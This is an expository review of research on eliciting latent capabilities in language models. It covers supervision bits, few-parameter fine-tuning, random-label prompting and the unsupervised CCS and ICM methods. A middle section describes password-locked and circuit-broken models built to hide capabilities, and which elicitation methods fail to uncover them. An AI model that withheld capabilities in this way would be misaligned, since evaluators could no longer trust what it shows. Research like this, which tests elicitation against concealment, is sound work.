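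In the earlier case, where only one of 1,024 concepts counts a certain solution as correct, the label True is rare and gives 10 bits. The label False is far more likely, but it removes only one candidate and gives 0.0014 bits, so the average is only about 0.011 bits. The solution that could cause a collapse is therefore close to the worst one to label for someone who doesn't yet know the answer.

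When one example conveys many bits, they usually come from how the example was chosen or from a written label, rather than from a binary verdict. A supervisor who knows the intended concept can pick the one solution that is correct only under that concept, and the choice of solution then carries most of the information. The label may also be text. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", whose possible answers include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One answer shows what kind of reply is wanted, but it can convey more than one bit because a written answer has many more than two possible values. An example may also work by luck, and selecting it for its results can add information. A researcher who tries 1,000 single examples and reports the best one has used up to 10 bits of test results to choose it.

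*Bits That Count* finds that a few bits in a single example can unlock much of a model's performance. This is compatible with the points above, but it gives no reason to expect as much from one True or False label, especially from a supervisor who is right 55% of the time.

### What happens when a model gets the knowledge first

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, tests the theory on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues previewed its main results. The models were Llama 3 at 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when training elicited a capability, and rose at first when it taught one. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

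To test whether prior knowledge causes the difference, the experimenters taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before training it on the target task. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, which may differ in many ways besides what the model already knows.

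The experiment shows that prior knowledge lowers the number of bits, but other things can lower it too, such as the simplicity of the rule. A model might learn "True if the solution mentions pencils" from a few labels even if it had never drawn that distinction before. Low EDL therefore shows that the model was close to the concept when training began, but not necessarily that the concept was latent. That closeness may be all that matters for predicting how many labels one needs.

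Training can also elicit at first and teach later, which may be why accuracy kept rising with Shrivastava and colleagues' larger golden training set. Measuring EDL per label at several training set sizes between about 2,000 and 30,000 examples would test this directly.

The experiments in *Bits That Count* also give a practical rule about capacity. Fine-tuning often trains only a small add-on, called an *adapter*, and leaves the model's original weights fixed. Adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at an EDL of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. An adapter with 1,000 parameters would thus reach its limit at about 10 to 100 bits in elicitation and above 1,000 bits in teaching. Oddly, a parameter holds less when the model already has the capability, and Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis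 for these thresholds is still an open question.

### Training a handful of parameters

Limiting the number of trainable parameters is a cruder way to limit how much a model can learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning by training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. This pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes.

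Ten 16-bit parameters can store at most 160 bits, far fewer than the 4,096 needed to specify an arbitrary rule on twelve yes-or-no features. If training changes only those ten parameters, whatever it achieves must therefore draw mostly on what was already in the network. Finding the right values for them can still take a great many labels. Polarity, for example, is only one bit, but finding it takes about 270 labels when they are 55% accurate.

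Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They changed each weight matrix W in the model to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and layers can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

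A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, which store 208 bits in total. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each solution it wrote that ended in the right answer. It wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 binary rewards. The rewards could therefore have contained over 400 times as many bits as the trained numbers could store.

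It is less clear how much those 13 parameters added. The gain could be 15 points or about 3, because Morris and colleagues give the model's score before training as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table, which lists 76.0% for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Their results after training on harder problems are more convincing. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters captured about two thirds of the improvement.

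Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did much worse on GSM8K than reinforcement learning. It scored 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that the model has no way to separate these from the details that do. A reward contains at most one bit, but all of it concerns correctness. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. That would be elicitation, but training may have elicited a habit of writing long answers rather than a concept such as correctness.

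Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, show that a parameter count doesn't determine how much supervision training needs. On ten models from four families, they trained the same kind of adapter, with the same storage limit, using either GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Morris and colleagues had used, or Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation tries values for the adapter's few parameters, records what fraction of a batch of problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next values. On the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it needed about 2,000 scored answers on average to overtake GRPO's final accuracy, measured on the model's single most likely answer. GRPO used 101,000, about fifty times as many, though the comparison somewhat favours Bayesian optimisation because it could optimise that measure directly and GRPO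 couldn't.

Near-chance scoring would widen the gap between how much supervision is needed and how much the adapter stores. If a checker judged each answer correctly only 55% of the time, a 10-point difference between two settings would look like a 1-point difference. Telling the settings apart would take at least 100 times as many scores, about 200,000 instead of 2,000, but the adapter would be no larger.

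### Models with a capability hidden on purpose

In most experiments, nobody knows for certain whether the capability was there before training. Researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a capability in a model themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit them without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could judge the quality of the answers, but it was less reliable.

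Hofstätter and colleagues later built models with more thoroughly hidden capabilities. Their method was based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability in both the older and newer models, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the newer models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

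These results support the link between elicitation and small amounts of data when the model certainly had the capability. They also show that prompting and steering can both fail to elicit a capability the model has. It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary models. The 2024 paper notes that password-locked models differ from elicitation failures that might arise naturally. Training a model to withhold an ability usually creates a specific barrier, which a few demonstrations may remove more easily than they would bring out a concept that pretraining never connected to the task.

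### Counting bits when the labels are near chance

EDL works best with accurate labels. Labels from a supervisor who is right 55% of the time contain so little information that almost any training run on them will look like elicitation. If the supervisor's errors are random and the model starts by giving even odds, 2,560 such labels can't raise EDL above about 18.5 bits, whether the model already knew the concept or had to learn it from scratch.

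Sampling noise is nearly as large as the quantity being measured. Once a model has learned both the concept and the supervisor's error rate, its loss on each label is 0.86 bits if the supervisor was right and 1.15 bits if the supervisor was wrong. Over 2,560 labels, chance alone shifts the total by about 7 bits in either direction. Estimating the final loss from 2,971 test labels of the same quality introduces a similar error, and the combined uncertainty is about 10 bits. Choosing one concept out of 1,024 also takes 10 bits of information, so a single run couldn't reliably show that training had made that choice.

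The larger problem is that EDL measures how well the model predicts the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose training succeeds and the model gives the right answer 90% probability on every solution. Its loss on new labels from the same supervisor would still be about 1.58 bits each, worse than the 1 bit from guessing at random, because 45% of those labels are wrong and the model gives each of them only 10% probability. If the loss on the first pass averaged about one bit per label, the EDL would be around −1,500 bits. By contrast, a model that learned to imitate a supervisor's preference for long solutions could have a positive EDL without learning anything new about correctness.

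An experiment can avoid these problems by making the two measurements separately. Golden labels on a small sample give an EDL that reflects the concept itself, and so a rough idea of the model's prior. A separate run on near-chance labels, scored against golden test labels, shows whether the weak supervision was enough. If a model in that second run went from guessing to 77% accuracy after training on 2,560 labels with random errors, the 18.5-bit limit means that the labels could have supplied only a tiny part of what it takes to judge arithmetic solutions. Nearly all of the rest must have come from the pretrained model or from the text of the solutions.

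## Why do few-shot prompts with random labels often work?

Four examples labelled by coin toss raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the arithmetic task by about 10 points, even though the labels contained no information about which solutions were correct. Labels from a near-chance supervisor are almost as uninformative. Sixteen labels with 55% accuracy carry at most 0.12 bits in total, and on average 8.8 of them are right, compared with 8 for coin tosses. Experiments with random labels therefore show roughly what a model can do with a few-shot prompt labelled by such a supervisor.

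### The 2022 experiment

The natural explanation of few-shot prompting is that the model works out the task from how the examples pair inputs with labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set of label words. It used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets, of which 16 were classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and 10 were multiple-choice. Each prompt had 16 examples. The two largest models, one of them GPT-3, ran on only six of the datasets.

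Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every model. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no examples. Using more than eight examples hardly helped with either kind of label, which would be surprising if the model were learning a rule from them. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its multiple-choice gain from the examples even when every label was wrong, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

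Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to find out where the gain came from. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from another collection of text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The effect of replacing the label words with random English words depended on how they obtained the model's answer. In the usual *direct* method, the model predicts the label from the input, and the replacement lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. In the *channel* method, the model scores how probable the input is given each label, so it never has to produce a label, and performance fell by at most 2 points.

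The format mattered too. Prompts that listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well language models detect illicit promotion, also found that a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

A theory that fits these results had appeared the year before. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every document in the pretraining data has a hidden concept that shapes its text, such as "short biography". A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it makes the same inference:

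p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model's prediction is thus an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. In the paper's example, the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 favours "Polish". Neither statement is about Curie, but together they show that the next word should be a nationality rather than, say, an occupation.

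Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model's prediction becomes the best possible one if the intended concept θ* is sufficiently different from every rival θ:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token of an example (a token is a word or part of one). The ε terms stand for noise from the prompt's unnatural form, in which unrelated examples follow one another. The sum runs over every token in the example, including the label at the end, so the input text counts as evidence about the task in the same way as the label.

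A prompt might contain film reviews, each followed by the word Positive or Negative at random, so that "dull and endless" may get Positive and "beautifully acted" Negative. The reviews make tasks about arithmetic or football results unlikely, and the words Positive and Negative make it unlikely that the task is to name the film's genre. If the review and its label word are together 1,000 times as probable in a sentiment task as in a genre task, one example supplies about 10 bits of evidence for the sentiment task over the genre task, whichever of the two words follows the review.

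A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab connects the theory to the 2022 experiment by arguing that random labels remove one source of evidence, the pairing of inputs and labels, but leave the inputs, the label words and the format. According to the post, random pairings also add some noise.

That noise can be large without changing the answers. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers only two hypotheses about a task's labels: they follow sentiment and are right 90% of the time, or they are coin tosses. Each right label multiplies the odds in favour of sentiment by 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2. Eight of each reduce the odds by a factor of about 3,500. But the coin-toss hypothesis gives both label words the same probability, so even a tiny remaining weight on sentiment determines which word is more probable. The learner becomes far less confident, but its accuracy doesn't change,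 and most of these experiments measure only accuracy or something close to it.

Real models follow this account only approximately. Xie and colleagues tested it on small networks trained on artificial text, where in-context learning appeared only if the text had hidden concepts. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert priors, cites evidence that large models violate the *martingale property*. A learner has this property if its predictions are not expected to drift in any direction as it sees more data of the kind it predicts. A Bayesian learner must have it whenever the order of the examples carries no information.

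The theory also implies that random labels can't fully specify the arithmetic task. A prompt of worked solutions followed by True or False strongly suggests that the task is about correctness, but if the labels are random, whether the model takes "correct" to mean that every step is right or that the final number is right depends on its prior.

### Recognition stays flat and learning grows

Random labels allow task recognition but not task learning, which depends on how inputs are paired with labels. Pan and colleagues tested how each changes with scale by running GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) models with three kinds of label.

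| Labels in the prompt | What the model can use | Small models, few examples | Largest models, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Recognition only | About as good as golden | Little better than small models |
| Abstract (numbers, letters or symbols) | Learning only | Mostly below random | Well above random, sometimes close to golden |
| Golden | Both | Best, by a small margin | Best, by a larger margin |

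With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with gold labels, but the largest LLaMA model did not. Abstract labels helped less on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The table also explains much of the 2022 result. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, a setting where recognition accounts for most of the performance. As models grow, scores rise with golden labels but not with random ones, so random labels lower the score by more. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the distinction between recognition and learning, attributing them to separate sets of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text.

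Some tasks are too unusual for a model to recognise from pretraining. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment in which GPT-3 saw examples that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and then continued the pattern almost perfectly. This task is unlikely to occur in pretraining text, so GPT-3 must have inferred it from the pairings, and random labels would have been useless. The post suggests that the model might have combined operations it already had, such as swapping and copying. If so, the pairings selected a combination of known operations, which takes fewer bits than specifying an arbitrary rule.

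### When the pairings matter

The 2022 averages hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets with a slightly different set-up and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels in the prompt. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 on a hate speech dataset, and the low slopes were mostly on datasets that the model could hardly do. A model that is guessing can't lose much from bad labels, so some of the apparent robustness was poor performance. At the average slope, raising the share of correct labels from 50%, which is chance with two classes, to 55% would increase the model's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

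The same paper reports a gap of 80 points on hate speech between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. This shows that GPT-J was using the pairing of inputs with labels, but it overstates how much random labels hurt accuracy. With two possible labels, entirely wrong labels contain as much information as correct ones, because a learner only has to swap them. A model that follows the wrong labels perfectly will score close to zero when graded against the correct ones.

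This makes flipped labels a good test of whether the pairings can override a model's prior about what the label words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about chance.

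Instruction tuning made the prior harder to override. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below chance, although it was better than PaLM at learning from meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". A base model may therefore be easier than its instruction-tuned version to correct with good labels or mislead with bad ones.

Later studies agree only partly about model size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, which is that small models concentrate on the most important features of a task, while large ones cover more features and so pick up more noise. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says in its subtitle that small models "cannot flip their labels". But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn flipped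 labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Two of those models, with different architectures, had only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Prompting also seems worse at this than training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task where the model answers whether a list of steps leads back to the start, and swapped the answers Yes and No. Prompting alone did very badly on the swapped version, and fine-tuning did much better. The swap is a single bit, and a handful of consistently flipped examples contain more than enough information to reveal it. The bit counts from Bayes' rule therefore give the number of labels a good learner needs, but a model reading a prompt may need more or may never learn the swap.

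Correct pairings also matter more when the label contains a lot of information about its input. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels among the example recordings given to audio-language models. The models still followed the answer format and recognised the speaker's emotion about as well as before, but their transcriptions became noticeably worse.

### Random labels on four tasks in 2026

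In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tried random labels on the four datasets from the original internal coherence maximization experiments. They used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K (the arithmetic task) and Llama 3.1 70B for the other three.

| Task | Effect of random labels | Comparison with golden labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (judging responses to requests) | One example clearly beats zero-shot | Within 1 point of golden few-shot |
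| TruthfulQA (judging answers to questions) | Four examples add about 13 points | One round of the model's own labels moves closer to golden |
| GSM8K (judging worked solutions) | Four examples add about 10 points, then no more | About 61%, against 68% with 16 golden labels |
| Author gender (which blog post a man wrote) | Clearly worse than zero-shot | Golden labels reach about 78%, zero-shot about 75% |

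On Alpaca, the model needed to do little more than recognize the task. A single example showed it what the inputs looked like and how to answer, so gold labels helped little.

On author gender, by contrast, random labels hurt performance. The zero-shot prompt was already within about 3 points of the best golden result, so the examples could do little more to help the model recognise the task, and their random labels were mostly noise. The same 70-billion-parameter model did well with random labels on Alpaca, so its size alone doesn't explain the loss. A user who has only random or near-chance labels can't assume that adding examples to the prompt is harmless.

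On the arithmetic task, one can split the gain in two with a ratio from *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. It takes the difference between golden and random labels and divides it by the difference between golden labels and no examples:

(golden − random) / (golden − zero-shot) ≈ (68 − 61) / (68 − 51) ≈ 0.41.

About three fifths of the gain therefore came from examples whose labels carried no information about correctness. The other two fifths, or 7 points, required informative labels. Those labels didn't necessarily teach the model a new skill, since sixteen golden labels contain at most 16 bits, far too few to explain how to check arithmetic. But 16 bits could be enough to indicate which of several notions of correctness applies, or how often to answer True. The model's own predictions, fed back as labels, also did better than random labels after two rounds, so informative labels don't have to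 come from a person.

Near-chance labels in a prompt would close very little of this gap. If accuracy rises linearly with the share of correct labels, labels that are 55% accurate would add about 0.7 points to the 61% from random ones. Even 128 such labels, the most Shrivastava and colleagues used, contain less than one bit of information. Selecting one concept out of 1,024 takes at least 1,384 of them, so supervision this weak requires fine-tuning or much longer prompts.

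All four datasets were also easy in that True and False were about equally common and no widespread feature was more salient than the truth, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. In recognition, the model picks whichever concept the inputs and label words make most probable, which on these tasks was the intended one.

### What a sentence of description is worth

A supervisor who can't label well may still be able to explain what the labels should mean. In the Bayesian account, a description such as "decide whether the review is favourable" is direct evidence of the concept. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure a description's value by the number of extra examples that would reduce the model's error by the same amount.

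They start with a task that consists of d unknown numbers, which a learner estimates from noisy examples. A description gives a guess at all d numbers with precision c, which is one over the variance of the truth around the guess. If the description is certain to apply and the learner knows little else, it is worth about

c + d + 1

examples before the learner has seen any. With d = 5 and c = 100, that comes to about 106 examples.

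Even a small chance that the description is about the wrong task removes most of this value at the start. If the chance is 10%, the same description is initially worth fewer than 5 examples, and making it more precise barely helps. Without examples, the learner can't tell whether the description applies, so it has to hedge on every task. Examples let it check, and after 100 of them the description is worth about 84 more examples.

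Nguyen and colleagues then gave language models lists of numbers to predict, together with a description of the average. The most precise description helped an ideal Bayesian predictor as much as 34.6 examples would. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol as much as about 35 examples when they could reason before answering, but only as much as about 6 and 10, respectively, when they couldn't. The base models in the random-label experiments answered without reasoning, so the lower figures are probably a better guide for them.

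A wrong description with no warning made every model do worse than it did with a single example and no description. When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, and it was wrong that often, the description's value to the ideal predictor fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0. Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol matched that lower value with reasoning, but without reasoning they gained only about as much from the description as from 1 example.

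Another experiment gave models written notes about how to sort messages into two folders. The correct rule was one of 60, each based on two properties of the message, and a specific note narrowed these to 2. When the prompt already contained two sorted messages, the note helped Claude Haiku 5.5 as much as 9.9 more examples and GPT-6 Sol as much as 9.5, both with reasoning, compared with 11.4 for the ideal predictor. A note with a stated 50% chance of being wrong helped only as much as about 3 more examples.

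Cutting 60 equally likely rules to 2 takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of information. It would take at least 680 labels with 55% accuracy to supply that much. One reliable sentence can therefore replace hundreds of near-chance labels, provided the model already has the concept and understands the words. However, these tasks were artificial, and the prompt listed the properties that a rule could use. On the arithmetic task, "say whether the solution is correct" could mean either that every step is correct or that the final number is right. The supervisor would have to notice the ambiguity and write "answer True only if every step is right".

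## Can a model find the intended concept with no labels at all?

If one good sentence can replace hundreds of near-chance labels, a model might be able to find the intended concept with no labels. There are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to mark 2,560 solutions True or False, and a method without labels needs some other basis for choosing one. Researchers have mainly relied on two properties: true labels should give a statement and its negation opposite answers, and a model that knows the concept should be able to predict each label from the others.

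### Opposite answers to opposite statements

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the negation property. CCS turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Before training, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Otherwise the easiest thing for the probe to detect would be the last word. Training then minimises the average of

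[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time. The confidence term on the right penalizes this, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero.

This loss doesn't determine the probe's polarity. Both of its terms are zero for a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one, and they stay zero if the ones and zeros are swapped, so the loss can't distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the golden labels and reported the better one. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so such conjunctions should fall into the false group.

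Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Misleading prompts also hurt it less. For one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy stayed above 80%.

Features other than truth can also satisfy the loss. A probe that answers "Yes" to every long solution and "No" to every short one is perfectly consistent and confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that CCS does not optimise for knowledge, and finds that it performs about as well as unsupervised methods that don't use negation. Burns and colleagues also got 70.1% accuracy with no consistency loss, using the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. CCS probably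 worked because truth was the most prominent difference between the paired texts in these datasets.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method Wen and colleagues used on the arithmetic task, adds a stronger requirement. Show the model all the labelled examples except one, and ask how probable it finds the missing label. Doing this for every example and adding up the logarithms gives the *mutual predictability* of the labels:

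P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

The score is high if the labels follow a single concept that the model can pick up from the examples. It is also high if every label is True, which is easy to predict and useless. ICM therefore counts the contradictions I(D) under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct, and combines the two quantities:

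U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the score behaves. The scores are calculated with natural logarithms and α = 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value.

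| Labels for 1–4 | Pattern | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Harmlessness | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | Harmlessness reversed | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | Mixed | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | Always True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The mixed labelling scores badly because no familiar concept ranks honesty above lying but hacked tests above correct code. The reversed labelling is as consistent as the intended one, and scores lower only because the model learned the meanings of "harmless", "True" and "False" in pretraining. If nonsense words replaced these labels, the two labellings would score equally and the polarity would be undetermined, as it is in CCS.

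The all-True labelling scores highest despite its contradictions, because a few contradictions have little effect on the score when α is 50. I(D) is 4 here because it counts each contradictory pair twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. The full search runs as follows.

1. Give random labels to eight examples and repair any contradictions.
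2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that the consistency rule connects to labelled ones get much more weight, for instance 100 times as much.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. Repair any contradictions by trying each consistent combination of labels for the pair and keeping the one with the highest score.
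5. Keep the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search, making the search less likely to accept bad moves. This borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck. The eight random labels serve the same purpose as in a few-shot prompt. Accuracy was close to chance without them. Starting with random or zero-shot labels on every example often trapped the search in a poor labelling.

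The choice of α affects which labels the search accepts. Every term in P(D) is negative, so adding a label lowers the score unless it makes the existing labels easier to predict. At α = 50, a label the model is 90% sure of lowers the score by about 5 points. The search would accept such a drop about 59% of the time at the start, but only about 1% of the time after 2,500 steps, so late labels have to support the earlier ones to be accepted. Wen and colleagues report that a high α usually gives better labels but can reject too many, and they lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was slow.

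### How close ICM comes to golden labels

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the last three columns, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on labels from the named source.

| Task and model | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
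| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair of responses, and the test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat individual annotators by 2.5 points at predicting the majority vote.

On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. One would expect this of a method that can only bring out concepts the model already has. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference that no model could guess, for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

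They also tried the approach on a commercial scale. They used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, with the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on those labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on production-grade human labels. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average, with the unsupervised one higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

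The benefit of human labels is clearer in the reward models themselves. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the unsupervised Sonnet reward model averaged 79% after training on 5,000 pairs, which was better than the model trained on 512 human labels but worse than the one trained on 5,000. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of the test, where most of the reward models scored near chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than even 5,000 human labels.

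Thousands of long examples don't fit in a prompt, so the Claude experiments replaced the search described above with a variant. It starts from zero-shot labels and splits the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes the model on the labels of all the other parts, then relabels the part left out. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it. This variant doesn't use annealing or compute U, so its success is evidence for consistent self-training in general rather than for ICM's search.

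### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM apart and tested pieces of it on the same datasets, leaving out mutual predictability.

One version used only consistency. It took the model's zero-shot predictions, labeled at most one of several conflicting answers to a question True, and fine-tuned the model on those labels. This worked almost as well as fine-tuning with golden labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA.

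Predictions no better than chance can still give good training labels. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 80% for a correct solution and 70% for a wrong solution to the same problem. If the solutions are labelled separately, both get True, so half the labels are wrong. The rule keeps True only for the solution with the higher probability, which makes both labels right. The model's probabilities already distinguished the two solutions, but its general bias towards True hid this. At test time the fine-tuned model labels one solution at a time, since a user may not have several candidate answers to compare.

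Another version, *bootstrapping*, uses the model's own predictions as labels in its prompts. Its zero-shot predictions label the examples in 8-shot prompts, and its predictions from those label the examples in prompts with up to 128 examples. Two rounds closed most of the gap to few-shot prompts with golden labels on some of the datasets. Extra rounds added at most one or two points, and choosing only the model's most confident predictions made little lasting difference.

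Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mostly to mutual predictability. In their tests, removing the consistency rule barely lowered performance on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always led to every example getting the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues' results don't directly contradict this, since bootstrapping probably raises mutual predictability as a side effect. But they do show that the compute-intensive search for it is mostly unnecessary on these tasks, and that getting close to the golden score on fewer than 3,000 examples isn't a demanding test.

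The larger training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca improved fine-tuning on golden labels by about 10 points, but the unsupervised versions mostly gained nothing. Several collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data when the model kept relabelling its own examples during training. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but brought no improvement. Nobody has reported ICM results on the larger sets.

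Methods that rely on the model's own labels should hit a ceiling. The model derives those labels from its weights and the unlabelled solutions, so they can't add any information about correctness that isn't already in one or the other. Golden labels can add such information, so the 10 points roughly measure what they supplied beyond what these methods could elicit, although a better unsupervised method might recover some of those points.

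### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran Wen and colleagues' published code, using settings that Wen's team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, accuracy reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues. One could stop the search when accuracy peaks, but finding the peak requires golden labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

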